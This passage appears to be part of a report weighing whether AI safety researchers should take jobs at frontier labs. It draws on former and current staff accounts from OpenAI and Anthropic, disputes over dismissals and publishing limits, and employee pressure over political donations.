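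OpenAI and the researchers agree that Korbak talked to METR, Wang opened an executive's email and Balesni shared documents outside the company. They disagree about whether the rules allowed this, whether the three did anything else, and why OpenAI acted. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, but nobody outside the company can check its account without them. The researchers give more detail, but they are inferring OpenAI's motive. The most useful evidence would be the written rules in force that September and how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things.

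OpenAI seems to tolerate some public dissent by its staff. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the pace of AI development, whereas in 2024 the four current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. But a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people, so the petition is weak evidence of how safe one employee would be in dissenting alone.

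Sharing information with outsiders looks riskier than voicing an opinion. By his own account, Aschenbrenner had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts, and OpenAI gave this as a main reason for firing him. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security. In both cases employees thought they were following normal practice, but the company later decided otherwise.

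The reforms of 2024 did not address this risk, because a promise about equity doesn't protect anyone's job. They did make it easier to criticise OpenAI after leaving. The three researchers could publish a detailed letter within about a week of losing their jobs, whereas under the old exit papers they would have had to choose between that letter and their vested equity. Balesni's understanding was that senior people supported his work, but he was still dismissed. Before sharing documents with an outside group, an employee should get written permission that names the recipient and the material, from someone with the authority to give it.

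## What Kokotajlo and other former staff concluded about working inside a lab

Contracts determine what an employee may say about a lab, but whether she should work there depends on how much a safety researcher can get done inside. Former employees have written most freely about that, and Daniel Kokotajlo has said more than most.

### Kokotajlo's two years at OpenAI

Kokotajlo later told Vox that he joined in 2022 with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He described the plan he had in mind in an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). AI companies would test for long-term risks and commit in advance to what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and lawmakers could then use those commitments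 as a template. When OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, in August 2024, Kokotajlo called it "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

By then Kokotajlo had been gone for four months. His worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and OpenAI quickly rehired him. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He told Goldman that these events "sort of sealed the deal." He felt that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "consolidating power" since then, though he said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

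Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing bears most directly on a researcher's daily work. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. By August 2024, he counted about 16 people working on AGI safety, down from about 30. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, describing them as "just people sort of individually giving up".

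Kokotajlo was partly guessing at other people's motives, and one of the best-known people to leave had already given a different reason. In August, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman announced he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He said a lack of support for this work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo's count is therefore good evidence that many safety staff left, but weaker evidence of why.

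Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He told Goldman that he had learned "a bunch of useful stuff" and had probably made a positive difference. But he regretted staying too long, since he had been thinking of leaving before the board crisis and "should have just done it". He still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI.

In September 2025 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had been "very tempted" to sign the exit papers. He could have signed and donated the money to safety research, or signed and criticised OpenAI anyway, betting that it wouldn't sue. He was still unsure whether refusing had been right, although he confirmed that he had kept his equity in the end. In the same interview he called whistleblowers a "last resort" while no regulation forces AI companies to be transparent.

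His more recent advice is about other kinds of work. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, comes with a list of things listeners can do. Hardware specialists can build devices to check that countries keep an agreement to slow AI down, and policy specialists can work on computing limits, whistleblower protections and government expertise. The list doesn't include research at a lab. But he relies on whistleblowers as a last resort, which requires people with a conscience to take lab jobs, so his position is hard to read as a call for everyone to stay out.

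### Leike, Brundage, Sharma and Coxon

Jan Leike had more authority at OpenAI than Kokotajlo and made a complaint that is easier to check. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team he co-led 20% of its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024), the team had reportedly not received that share, and several senior people left it citing a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike was still willing to work at a frontier lab, and within weeks he moved to Anthropic to do similar research.

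Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too tight for him. He also wanted to be less biased, because it is hard to judge an organisation impartially while working in it. Brundage supports Kokotajlo's claim that publishing had become difficult, but attributes the difficulty to the ordinary caution of a famous company.

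Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, published a much vaguer letter when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported that he had achieved what he hoped to at the company and was proud of his work. He feared for the world because of "a whole series of interconnected crises", with AI only one of them. Gizmodo quoted the line that drew attention, that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same thing in himself and in society at large. A candidate can't do much with this claim, because it would be true of most workplaces.

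Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 raises a problem that researchers can't solve by choosing a better employer. According to Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had interviewed him and who discussed the case on the public television station TPT, Coxon helped train models at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but decided within months that no company could do this work safely. He left Anthropic after four months, two months short of his vesting cliff. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", and he left the industry.

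However, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he had not called it fake.

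Coxon's observations at Anthropic count mildly in the company's favour, and his warning is a forecast. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so he had a better view of the race to build models than of life on a safety team. A commentator in Fortune (2026) argued that giving up his Anthropic shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions. That is only partly right, since he still held OpenAI equity. But he attacked OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, and if his warning affected that equity's value, it probably lowered it.

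### The case for taking the job

A safety researcher inside a lab can experiment on models that outsiders have never seen. In its guide, 80,000 Hours also lists more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators as advantages. If she finds a way to make a model safer, she can take it directly to the colleagues training the next one, while a university researcher has to hope that they read her paper and find it convincing.

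Some work hardly exists outside AI labs, such as writing a lab's rules for releasing models and protecting those models from theft. 80,000 Hours argues that people in such jobs can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall, and that labs find the jobs hard to fill. Good practice can also spread between labs. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the dangers of its models, which seems to have influenced the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind created over the following year.

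The best recent evidence that staff can influence a lab's leaders comes from a dispute over political donations. Brockman was a major early backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. He and his wife had promised it $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

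OpenAI employees objected to the company's links with the super PAC Leading the Future. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an employee describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify those links. Staff were pleased when OpenAI published a post on 1 June distancing itself from the group. By July, seven current employees had also given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). At the end of September, the New York Times reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not give Leading the Future the rest of the money he had promised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the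 staff with his decision.

This was a real concession by one of the most powerful people at the company, and outsiders who objected to the donations had no comparable access to him. But it was late and partial. The Brockmans had already given $25 million by June, the super PAC had spent tens of millions, and the midterm elections were about five weeks away. One of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which is hard to reconcile with the post that had pleased the staff. The public was angry too, so nobody can tell how much the employees achieved by themselves. They changed what Brockman did with his own money, which is easier than changing when OpenAI releases a model. In the same week, the press reported that the company had fired three safety researchers.

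Staff pressure had a much larger effect in November 2023. After employees threatened to leave, Altman returned and the safety-focused directors left the board. Employees therefore have power over a lab, but a safety researcher shares it with many colleagues who may want something else.

People who have worked at a lab also find it easier to get others to listen to them later. Millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted more than 100 million views for Coxon's resignation post, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. This kind of attention seems too unpredictable to plan a career around. Leike was the most senior of the three and had the most concrete complaint, yet Coxon's post got more than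 16 times as many views. Kokotajlo had also published a forecast of AI progress before he joined OpenAI, and might have found readers without the job.

### The case against joining

The main argument against working at a frontier lab is that it exists to build more powerful AI, and nearly everyone there helps it do so faster, which leaves less time to learn how to make such systems safe. 80,000 Hours finds this argument "very powerful" and advises readers who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe to avoid most jobs at these companies, including sales, communications, operations and research on making models more capable, unless they greatly trust the leadership.

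Critics who oppose lab work altogether extend the argument to safety teams. Developers first valued reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a way to control models. It also turned models into products that people would pay for, and the revenue funded bigger models. These critics think a safety team does harm by making the next model more useful and by letting the company present itself as careful. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research can speed up AI but guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect, and people who disagree about which is larger will disagree about almost every safety job at a lab.

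A common reply is that the lab would hire someone else anyway. This is a weak defence of joining, because if the next candidate would do nearly the same work, a safety researcher who takes the job adds little safety as well as little harm. The reply makes more sense for someone who cares much more about safety than the other applicants, since she might choose different projects or object when they would keep quiet.

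Some people plan to join a lab so that they can raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. Critics see three problems with this. Labs are likely to share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, and a new hire may never become one. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because afterwards the company will keep her away from anything important. And there may never be one obvious moment to act. Coxon, for example, resigned over a general direction and had no particular violation to report.

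The job may also change the person who takes it. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink at the labs. He told Goldman that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view, so it is unsurprising when a company concludes that humanity would be best off if that company won the race. High pay also makes it harder to act on doubts. Candidates could instead work at government institutes, universities or independent evaluators such as METR. Someone a lab would hire for machine learning research can probably already do good research at one of these, which weakens the argument that she needs the lab for training. However, she would give up much of the access to unreleased models that she would have at a lab.

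### Correcting for who speaks

Nearly all the accounts above come from people who were unhappy enough to leave and write about it. Researchers who enjoyed their work at a lab and left on good terms seldom publish essays about it, and few people share the ones they do publish. Someone who reads only resignation letters will therefore think lab work is worse than it is.

Listening to current staff creates the opposite problem. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can describe, and many hold equity that could lose value if they said something damaging. They have also stayed because they find the work acceptable, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies select people who believe in their decisions. Even a new recruit's honest account may be shown to the company before publication. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that he was speaking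 only for himself but had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to discount its praise of lab jobs more than its warnings about them.

For everyone else, too, statements against their own side deserve the most weight. Former staff who left unhappy concede that useful safety work goes on inside the labs. Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good, Sharma was proud of what he had done, and Coxon did not dismiss his colleagues' work. None of them had an obvious reason, except perhaps politeness, to flatter a company he had just left, so a candidate can be fairly confident that a safety job at a lab can involve real safety work.

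Current staff concede that this work may not be enough. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A company gains little from such an admission, especially ten weeks before it sells shares to the public, even if talk of dangerously powerful AI can work as advertising. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a petition on the pace of AI development that July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). People with equity and careers at stake thus agree with those who left that safety staff do not control how fast the labs move.

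People on both sides also see a risk that working at a lab will change employees' judgement. Before starting a job on a lab's safety team, one researcher wrote that the work would probably change his views in ways he might not endorse in advance. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and some people will change their minds for good reasons.

Other claims are less secure. The evidence on publishing limits comes from two people who left OpenAI in 2024, and it may not describe other labs or OpenAI today. Candidates can ask a prospective manager which papers the team wanted to publish in the past year and what happened to them. Coxon may be right that competition will force Anthropic to cut corners, but four months without seeing it happen can't establish that. None of this testimony can show whether one more safety researcher reduces risk by more than she speeds up AI, because no employee can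 observe what would have happened without her.

A candidate can partly correct for the missing accounts by asking who has left the team in the past two years and contacting those who published nothing. At OpenAI in August 2024, Kokotajlo's figures implied about 14 such departures. A few conversations would have shown whether people were giving up, as he suspected, or had found other work.
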